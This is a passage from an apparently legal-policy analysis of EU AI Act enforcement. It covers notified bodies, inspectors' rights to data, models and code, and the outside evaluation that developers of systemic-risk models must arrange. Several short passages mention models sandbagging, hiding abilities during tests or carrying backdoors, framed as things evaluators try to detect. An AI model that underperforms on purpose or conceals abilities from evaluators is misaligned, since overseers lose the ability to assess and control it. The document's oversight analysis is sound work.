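The two delays make each other worse. Without standards, every seller of a high-risk biometric system needs a notified body, and so do manufacturers who would otherwise have used standards to assess their own products. If neither the standards nor common specifications are ready by December 2027, demand for notified bodies will peak when the fewest are available.

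### The dispute over self-assessment

The legislators explained in recital 125 that they limited third-party assessment, at least in the first phase of the law, because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety and standalone AI posed different kinds of risk. An organisation that tests lifts, for example, may not know how to judge whether a CV tool treats women fairly.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend some or all of the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III without a new law, though the Parliament or the Council can object. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The capacity condition could delay the extension indefinitely, because organisations have little reason to recruit experts in hiring software while no law requires their services. If NTIA was right that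 a mandate makes the auditing profession grow faster, the EU is wrong to look for capacity before imposing one.

Critics object that a company checking its own product is not subject to oversight, and American advocacy groups made a similar complaint about internal audits. Jacobs and colleagues add the more technical objection that internal control involves no follow-up visits, even though a system can become more biased as people use it.

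Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, use a mathematical model to show how a seller can have good paperwork and still sell harmful products. In the model, the seller chooses to supply only the minimum evidence that buyers or certifiers demand, and puts effort into preventing harm only as far as the risk of penalties makes worthwhile. They call the result "proxy compliance" when the seller does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

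In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 minus the seller's effort, *e*. The seller chooses *e* = *H* + Δ, up to a maximum of 0.6, where *H* is the pressure from the seller's own evidence and its customer's monitoring, and Δ is the pressure from independent audits. If switching products would be very costly for the customer, it has little reason to monitor the seller's product, so *H* is only 0.23. Without audits, the probability of harm is 0.37. Making it easier to switch reduces this to 0.27, and also adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. Audits with a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough to reduce it to zero even if switching remained very costly.

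The numbers are invented for illustration, so they do not measure how much harm self-assessment causes in Europe. The model explains why an employer might not make up for a weak check by the seller, especially after building its whole recruitment process around the tool. But it assumes that audits are independent, which may not be true of a notified body that the seller has chosen and pays.

Supporters of the Act's approach can reply that self-assessment is only the first stage. The provider must also keep its documentation, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Market surveillance authorities can investigate and order corrections. In Burnat and Davidson's model, an inspection after sale could deter a careless seller as effectively as an audit beforehand, if the seller expects to be inspected.

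So far, sellers have limited reason to expect an inspection. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Act's enforcement, and the following month *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement. Inspectors with few staff also tend to rely on complaints, as Raji and colleagues found in other industries. Complaints are more likely to expose a faulty medical device, whose failures doctors may notice, than a faulty CV-screening tool, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the software scored them or anyone else.

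## What may inspectors see under the AI Act?

The AI Act gives access rights to three kinds of inspector: notified bodies, which assess some high-risk systems before sale; market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules in each country; and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems itself. All three can start with documents and data, but they need stronger reasons to access the model or the code.

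| Material | Notified body | Market surveillance authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training, validation and test data | Where relevant and necessary | Where relevant and necessary | Where relevant and necessary |
| Trained model and its parameters | Only after other means have failed | Not named | Not named, but the Office can order "access" to a system |
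| Source code | No right | Only on two conditions | Only on the same two conditions |
| Premises | Where the provider designs, develops and tests the system | Any that the company uses for its business | Business premises in the EU |

### Notified bodies

A provider hands over its technical documentation when it applies to a notified body. In *High-risk AI transparency?*, a legal study of these access rights, Söderlund (2025) explains that this documentation covers how the developer built and tested the system, the main design choices, and the reasons for them.

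Point 4.3 of Annex VII, as published by the European Commission, also gives the body full access to the data used to train, tune and test the system, where it needs it. If the software looks for tumours in scans, for example, the data might show that nearly all the scans came from one hospital. Under point 4.4, the body can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

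Under point 4.5, the body may examine the model itself, including its "relevant parameters", only if this is necessary to assess compliance and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must also give reasons for its request. This could amount to white-box access, but the annex does not mention activations, gradients or fine-tuning. Because the body must try other reasonable means first, it cannot use the model's internals to decide where to look for faults.

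After certification, the provider must let the notified body into the places where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems. The notified body can also test certified systems again during its periodic audits. Since the Omnibus, all these rights also apply when a notified body assesses AI in a medical device or another regulated product.

The market surveillance authority may not learn what a notified body finds. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI*, point out that a notified body reports refused or withdrawn certificates to the notifying authority that supervises it, not to the market surveillance authority. The Act does not oblige the notified body to warn the market surveillance authority about possible risks it notices during an assessment.

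### Market surveillance authorities and the CV tool

The seller of a CV-screening tool assesses its own product, so a market surveillance authority may be the first outsider with a right to inspect how it works. The authority's powers come from Article 74 of the AI Act and from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, a general law on product checks that Article 74 extends to AI.

The authority can begin an inspection without telling the seller. The 2019 regulation lets it obtain products under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them, and the AI Act lets it do so remotely. An official could pose as an employer, subscribe to the tool and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This test could reveal a difference in scores but not the reason for it, because the official would have only black-box access.

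Article 74(12), on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, also gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation where relevant and necessary. From this, the official could learn whether the provider ever compared men's and women's scores, what it found and why it released the tool anyway. But the file contains only what the provider chose to write down, and it may lack detail because the Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, supply the required elements on a simplified form.

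The authority can also ask for the logs that the system generates automatically. These might show that scores changed sharply after an update in March, which a one-off test in June would miss. The authority must make a "reasoned request" for the logs. Micklitz and Sartor note that the Act does not explain how this differs from an ordinary request or how specific the reasons must be, so an unwilling seller could dispute whether the authority has given enough reasons.

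Article 74(12) also gives officials access to the training, validation and test data, again where relevant and necessary. The official inspecting the CV tool might find that most of the successful applicants in the training data were men, and that the word "women's" appeared mainly in rejected CVs. That would suggest where a bias came from. The official could then test the tool on CVs containing that word.

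Some of the evidence may be deleted before inspectors arrive. Under the new Article 4a, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider may use especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data is adequate. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not let other parties see it. This protects applicants, but an official who arrives a year later may be able to read the results of an ethnic bias test without being able to repeat the test.

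The data may also belong to another company. If the seller built its tool on someone else's language model, it probably never had that model's training data. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the seller needs to comply. If a national authority still cannot get information about the model, Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024) lets it ask the AI Office to enforce access. The Office then decides which information is relevant and has 30 days to pass it on to the authority.

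### Source code

Under Article 74(13), a market surveillance authority can see a high-risk system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and two conditions are met. The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Micklitz and Sartor trace these conditions to the European Parliament and describe access to code as particularly contentious.

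The code for the CV tool might contain a line that deducts points for a career break, or a filter that removes part-time workers before the model scores anyone. An official could find such a rule by reading the code. But if the tool learned from past hiring decisions to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", that preference is in the model's weights, and the code may show only how the company trained and ran the model.

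Article 74 does not mention the trained model or its parameters. The authority could rely on its general power to demand technical information and access to embedded software, but the seller could object that Annex VII, unlike Article 74, names the model explicitly. The law therefore gives the public authority a qualified right to the code and the notified body a qualified right to the model, which is likely to be more informative than the code for a tool based on machine learning.

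The 2019 regulation provides for unannounced inspections and entry to any business premises. The authority does not have to exhaust other methods first, as it does before reading the seller's code. The inspection must still be proportionate, and member states may require the authority to apply to a court. Emails found in the seller's offices might show when staff first learned of the bias.

An authority that finds a breach can order the seller to correct the tool, and can restrict or ban the tool if the seller does not. Before deciding, it must normally give the seller at least ten working days to respond, and it must state the exact grounds for its decision.

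The powers in Article 74 have applied since August 2026, but they will be of little use against a CV tool until the high-risk requirements begin in December 2027. Until then, the seller does not need the technical documentation the authority would ask for. Sellers of older, unchanged tools may never need it.

### The AI Office's new powers

The AI Office acts in place of the national authority for systems in its remit, such as a CV-screening tool that a chatbot developer builds on its own model. The 2024 text already gave the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over some of these systems. The Omnibus widened the Office's remit and set out in Articles 75a to 75d how it may use those powers.

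The Office can ask a company for documents, data and code by "simple request" or require them by formal decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it faces a fine if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. The Office can use these powers after a complaint or on its own initiative, even before it opens an investigation.

Its officials may also inspect a company remotely or in person. They can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and files, and question staff and record the answers. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether the inspection is needed.

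The right of entry applies only inside the EU. If a developer keeps its engineers and records in California, officials have to rely on remote inspections and formal demands.

Article 75a(6) adds two powers that Article 74 does not spell out for national authorities. The Office can order a company to retain data and documents, so that it cannot delete an old version of the tool's test results during an investigation. It can also order the company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" its AI systems. This wording is broad enough to cover the trained model, but it does not specify whether officials could examine the weights or would only get an account to run queries. The Office probably cannot use this power to avoid the limits on access to source code, because the preamble to the Omnibus forbids it to use a general power to get round the limits on a related, more specific one.

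The Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors to help it monitor companies. The Office would choose these auditors itself, whereas a company chooses its own notified body. But the Office does not have to appoint any, and the article does not list what its auditors may see. Member states' governments wanted firm limits on the Office's powers. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that one draft from the negotiations gave the Commission less flexibility than the previous one.

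Under Article 75c, a company that disobeys a formal decision or an order for access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, the limit is €7.5 million or 1%. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures in each case.

The Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until it cooperates. A company with an annual turnover of €365 million, or €1 million a day, could owe up to €50,000 for each day it refused an inspection ordered by decision. The list of refusals that can trigger these payments includes refusing a formal demand for information, an inspection or an investigation. It does not specifically mention refusing an access order under Article 75a(6), so the Office might have to argue that this amounts to refusing an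 investigation.

Companies have safeguards too. They can see the Office's preliminary findings and, under negotiated terms, much of its file, and they can challenge its decisions at the EU's Court of Justice. They can also offer binding commitments, which the Office may accept instead of pursuing the case. The Office must publish the main content of these decisions and name the companies involved, so applicants might eventually learn that it had found a fault in the tool, but they would not see any confidential evidence behind the finding.

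### Equality bodies and data protection authorities

Article 77 of the Act gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights a separate right. Digital Austria's government page *Article 77 AI Act* lists their fields, including data protection, equal treatment, consumer protection and the protection of employees. If several women complained that the CV tool had marked them down, a national equality body might want to see how the seller had tested it.

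The 2024 version of *Article 77* let such a body request any documentation the Act required for a high-risk system in the Annex III areas. The body only had to inform the market surveillance authority that it had done so. Under the amended version, the body must send its request to that authority, which has to hand over what the body needs and, if necessary, get it from the seller or the employer "without undue delay".

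The amendment widened the right in other ways. It covers "information" as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format, and no longer limits requests to systems in the Annex III areas. An authority with technical staff may also know better than an equality body what to ask the seller for.

But the equality body now depends on another office that has its own priorities and no fixed deadline for replying. If a country has not yet designated a market surveillance authority, the equality body has nobody to ask under Article 77. The preamble to the Omnibus preserves any powers these bodies have under other laws to question companies directly, so the effect will vary between countries.

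If the documents do not show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. Söderlund's description of this right predates the Omnibus, which left the right in place. Tests may be more useful than the documents, because the equality body can suggest which groups of applicants to compare without having to run the software itself.

### People with no right of access

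Researchers, journalists, campaigners and rejected applicants have no right under the Act to see a high-risk system's documentation, data, model or code. A university researcher could see confidential material if the AI Office appointed them as an expert, but cannot demand to be appointed. The employer that buys the CV tool must receive instructions for using it, but has no right to inspect the tool unless its contract with the seller provides one.

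A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority. Under Article 86, she can also ask the employer to explain clearly what part the tool played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. But the employer may know little more than the score, and Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to see how the seller tested the tool or how other applicants fared.

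Outsiders can consult the EU's public database of high-risk systems, but Micklitz and Sartor call the information in it relatively scarce. The database also covers systems that providers have judged not to be high-risk under an exemption. The Omnibus kept the duty to register these systems, which the Commission had proposed to abolish, but removed two items from the entry, including a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption. Outsiders can therefore see which exemption a provider has claimed, but not its reasoning. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the register but objects that the change weakens transparency.

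### Trade secrets and trade agreements

Everyone who obtains information while applying the Act must keep it confidential, including officials, notified bodies and any auditors they bring in. Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* shows that this duty expressly protects trade secrets and source code, except where EU trade secrets law allows disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The European Commission's *Recital 167* presents confidentiality as a way to build trust and cooperation between authorities.

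Söderlund argues that the Act puts into practice the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's idea of "qualified transparency". Under this idea, companies disclose their secrets in full to trusted experts, who examine them for the public and must keep them confidential. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, see a similar pattern in the rules for general-purpose models, where the public gets a summary of the training content and more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences.

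Much of the legal text supports Söderlund. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A seller's training data could easily qualify. But the same law allows other rules to require disclosure to public authorities in the public interest, and the AI Act contains such rules. The seller of the CV tool cannot refuse to show its data to a market surveillance authority merely by calling it a trade secret.

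The seller can still argue that the authority does not need the full data set, or has not exhausted its other options before asking for the code. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the Act, despite Article 78. Notified bodies are in a weaker position than authorities, because their access to the model is expressly subject to EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property. Many are private companies, so a provider may trust them less. Söderlund suggests that such worries explain why legislators dropped the Commission's original proposal to give notified bodies a right to source code.

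Söderlund also expects the Act to narrow what companies can call secret, because published standards will describe what a compliant provider does. This is less convincing, because a standard may show that a provider must test for bias but will not reveal the results. Giving those results to an official who must keep them confidential does not make them public either.

Trade agreements also protect source code. The EU's 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom, for example, generally bars each side from demanding access to source code owned by the other side's companies. The agreement has exceptions, including for courts and competition authorities, but a market surveillance authority that wanted a British seller's code might have to show that an exception covered its request. The two conditions in Article 74(13) could help it do so, because they limit the request to a particular system whose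 compliance could not be settled by other checks.

Söderlund considered market surveillance authorities to have the most far-reaching powers of any body under the Act, but since the Omnibus, the AI Office has had powers at least as strong over the systems it supervises. Only notified bodies have an express right to the trained model. Söderlund was also concerned that inspectors may receive everything they ask for and still not understand how a complex system reaches its decisions. Access to the model matters here because an official with the CV tool's documents, data and code, but not its weights, could not repeat Karvonen and Marks's experiment on the causes of biased hiring decisions.

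Söderlund warns that access depends on each authority's willingness to use its powers, and on its money and expertise. Governments that want to attract AI companies may prefer a lenient authority, and data protection authorities in several countries have already struggled with too little funding. A rejected applicant can ask an authority to investigate the CV tool, but Article 74 does not oblige the authority to examine the seller's files.

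## What outside testing must developers of the most capable models arrange in the EU?

If a CV-screening tool runs on another company's language model, the tool's conformity assessment does not cover that model. The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm across the EU, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

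Article 55 places extra duties on these developers. They must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). Neither duty mentions an outside evaluator, so a developer could argue that its own staff may do all the testing.

In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the AI Office treats involving outsiders as a key part of assessing and mitigating systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b). The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with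 systemic risk.

### What signatories promise

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the EU market. It must consider at least four risks: that the model could help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; that it could enable large-scale cyberattacks; that it could manipulate people on a large scale; and that humans could lose control of it.

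Appendix 3.5 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the signatory to have independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate the model. This duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer might need outside evaluators for cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience evaluating models. They must also have secure ways of handling information and agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. For evaluation teams in general, the Code's examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having designed a published and widely used test.

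To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach its own conclusions. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and the Code does not specify how large a fee would make an evaluator financially dependent. In July 2026, the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October but said its views might change.

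The developer, not the evaluators, decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input affected that decision. The Code's requirement is therefore closer to an evaluation than to a full audit.

The developer must also send the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must describe the access it gave them or arrange for them to describe it to the Office directly. The public may learn much less, because the developer only has to publish a summary of its own report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. However, the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

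### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The developer must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and risk-related abilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
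- It knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The talk *The EU Code of Practice*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the exception with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a developer trains all three together and shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it may be able to rely on that work for Sonnet, provided Sonnet has similar safeguards.

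The developer makes this comparison itself and justifies it to the AI Office. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A developer could therefore use an older model that no outsider had evaluated under the Code, as long as it knew the model well and had no reason to think its risks were unacceptable. If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

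The second exception applies if the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators it identified. The developer can then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Code sets no minimum fee, so a developer that offered too little might also fail to find an evaluator. It would have to justify to the AI Office its use of the exception.

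### What evaluators must receive

Before release, outside evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access, information, time and other resources. The Code applies the same description of these resources to the developer's own evaluation teams:

- **Access to the model.** This includes, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, raw output scores and chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.
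- **Information.** Evaluators should receive the instructions that the developer gives the model, relevant training data, test sets and earlier test results, again as appropriate.
- **Time.** The Code describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources.** Evaluators need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineering help to fix software faults that could make the model seem less capable than it is.

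The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train the model to do well on them.

For research after release, Measure 3.5 of the Code also requires the developer to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, including their chains of thought where these exist. The developer may give access through an online interface, on its own premises or equipment, or by publishing the model's weights. This duty does not apply to a risk for which the model is similarly safe or safer.

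Measure 3.5 gives researchers more than the AI Act does for high-risk systems, where they have no right to see the model. The developer still selects the researchers, but it has to publish its criteria. It must not sue or block them for their testing or for publishing what they find, provided that they follow certain rules, such as not intentionally disrupting the service or misusing people's data. The developer can delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

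### Why "appropriate" access is still unclear

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" only in general terms, as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer may meet this standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art is the forefront of research and technology beyond best practice.

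These definitions let the requirements change as testing improves, but they do not specify which materials an evaluator should receive for a particular model. They also give developers some influence over the standard. If all developers limited outsiders to querying their models, they could argue that this had become best practice.

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the terms more concrete in January 2026. They describe an evaluator's access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, with each higher level including everything in the one below.

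| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, including to helpful-only versions; chains of thought; the ability to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks its words | Full activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets |
| Information | Topics left out of the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; details of safeguards; brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests; the model's tools and settings | Breakdown of training data; full internal test reports and transcripts |
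| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |
| Matching term in the Code, as the authors read it | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to help design a dangerous virus and it refuses. With AL1, the evaluator can put the same question to a helpful-only version to find out whether the model could have helped. With AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions did not reveal. With AL3, the evaluator can also examine the model's activations for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging".

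The three dimensions can partly make up for one another. For example, access to output probabilities can save an evaluator time. But Charnock and colleagues argue that even complete training data cannot replace white-box access when the evaluator is looking for a backdoor (a secret trigger that changes the model's behaviour). Deeper access also takes longer to use.

The match between the access levels and the Code is the authors' interpretation, which the Commission has not adopted. They accept that others may read the Code differently. They inferred current practice from public documents, so they may have missed access that companies gave privately. They placed white-box access beyond the state of the art because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed commercial model.

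Parts of the Code suggest that AL1 is too low a minimum for many new models. The chapter's preamble recognises that developers will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art efforts to bring out a model's full abilities and gives fine-tuning as an example, which an evaluator with AL1 cannot do. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply, and they consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

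The Code is less clear about whether developers must provide white-box access. It names activations and gradients but qualifies the requirement with "as appropriate", which evaluators and developers could read differently. The Code also tells developers to consider the security risks of deeper access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such access could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, but expect that controlled interfaces and on-site testing could reduce the danger.

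In November 2026, the AI Office was still asking what access would be appropriate. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get the kind of access employees have to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The workshop's questions include how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, and when a developer could redact or delay their findings.

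### A minor update and a much more capable model

Suppose a developer has signed the Code, and its Model A has been through a full risk assessment with outside evaluators. The developer then releases Model A.1, a version of Model A trained further to work with spreadsheets. In quick tests, A.1 solves 31 of 100 hacking tasks, compared with 30 for Model A, and the other scores are the same.

The developer can probably treat A.1 as similarly safe if it foresees no new kind of harm and has kept the same safeguards. It would then have no obligations to outside evaluators before or after release. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, but under the exception such an update may receive no outside evaluation.

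If A.1 solved 50 of the hacking tasks instead, the exception would almost certainly not apply to cyberattacks, though it might still apply to the other three risks. The developer would need outside evaluators to test the model's hacking abilities, and AL2 would fit better than AL1 because the gain is large.

A series of small updates could be harder to police. If A.1 became the reference model for A.2, and so on, ten gains of one point each could take the score from 30 to 40 without an outside evaluation. The Code does not expressly require the developer to keep comparing its updates with Model A. The AI Office could object that a model without an outside evaluation has not undergone the full assessment and so cannot serve as a reference.

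The developer next builds Model B, which solves 80 of the hacking tasks and is far better than Model A at biology, persuasion and working alone for long periods. The exception for similar models does not apply, so the developer must arrange outside evaluations for all four risks and any others it has identified. If it holds a public call for 20 business days and then gives the evaluators another 20, it must open the call at least eight weeks before release.

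As Charnock and colleagues interpret it, Model B calls for AL2 or AL3. With AL2, the evaluators could fine-tune the model, see its output probabilities and learn how the developer ran its own tests. If they found a hacking ability that the developer had missed, they could not block the release, but the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why it still considered the risks acceptable. After release, the developer would also have to give free access to the independent researchers it selected.

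### Who has signed, and what other developers must show

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

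The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much outside testing will happen, because many do not make models with systemic risk. The experts who led work on the chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. According to the European Commission, most relevant developers have signed.

A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55. Unless the developer follows a European harmonised standard, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the text of *Article 55* on euaiact.com. The same applies to a signatory that does not follow the Code. The rules on systemic risk also cover open-source models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so publishing a model's weights does not remove the duty.

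The Act does not list what counts as adequate. A non-signatory could hire outside evaluators on its own terms, or argue that its internal tests are rigorous enough. The second argument would be hard to win because the AI Office considers outside evaluators important. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to request access to a model and evaluate it itself.

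## What can the AI Office demand from a model developer, and what has it demanded so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can request information from developers, evaluate their models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Its AI Office does this work, though references to the "AI Office" in the Act legally mean the Commission. By early December 2026, the Office had sent developers questions but did not appear to have evaluated a model.

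### Requests, evaluations, measures and fines

| Power | When can the Commission use it? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | To assess whether a developer complies with the Act | Obtain the documentation that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | If that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Obtain access to the model, including source code |
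| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Where necessary and appropriate | Require compliance or steps to reduce a risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | If a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading answers, or disobeys a request, a demand for access or a corrective measure | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

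Under the AI Act's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. This condition does not apply when it investigates systemic risks, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so it can then evaluate the model without asking questions first. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

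The AI Office may evaluate a model after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority must approve the alert, which must give the relevant facts and reasons. The Office can also investigate systemic risks without an alert.

Before demanding access or corrective measures, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The developer can then offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases.

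If the developer offers nothing, Article 93 allows the Commission to order steps to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Alarming answers to an information request would not be enough for such an order, although the Commission could still restrict or withdraw the model if it considered this necessary and appropriate.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for refusing access as for breaking the rules, 3% of turnover or €15 million, so a developer that expects to fail an evaluation cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing it. Commentaries disagree about the fine for refusing access. Christoph puts the maximum at 1% or €7.5 million, figures that the Act uses elsewhere for misleading answers about AI systems. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million under Article 101 and €200 million under Christoph's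 reading.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It normally has five years from the breach to impose the fine, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

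The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and an infringement seems likely at first sight.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions application programming interfaces (APIs), through which outside software can query a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation gives a much fuller list:

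- access through APIs;
- "internal access";
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it.

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the regulation does not limit it to that. On paper, this power is stronger than that of a notified body, which may examine a high-risk system's model only after other reasonable means have failed. It is also more specific than the Code of Practice, under which outside evaluators receive activations and gradients "as appropriate".

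The regulation does not mention activations, gradients or fine-tuning. But an evaluator who can inspect and modify the system's state could probably read and alter its activations, as Karvonen and Marks did when they removed the gender signal from hiring models. An evaluator with the weights and enough computing power could also calculate gradients and fine-tune the model.

All of this access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, which the Commission must state in its request. If the Commission wants to know whether a model will give instructions for making a virus, the developer could argue that querying the model is enough and that handing over the weights would create a needless security risk. This argument would be weaker if the Commission suspected that the model was hiding its abilities during tests, because the model's answers alone might not reveal that.

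A developer might also object that the implementing regulation goes further than the Act, because Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The Commission could reply that the Article's phrase "including source code" does not make the list exhaustive. Its legal basis would be less certain if it demanded the full training data as part of access to the model, because neither text lists training data. Neither text mentions entering a developer's premises either, though the AI Office can do this when it supervises AI systems.

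The regulation also prohibits developers from imposing technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum levels for the speed and volume of the model's responses. Without such a minimum, a developer could stretch a large experiment over weeks by setting a low daily query limit.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, which is also an aim of the Code of Practice. Without the logs, the developer would have less evidence if someone misused the evaluators' access. But it might still be able to keep some security records, because the logging has to stop only as far as necessary.

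### Who would carry out an evaluation

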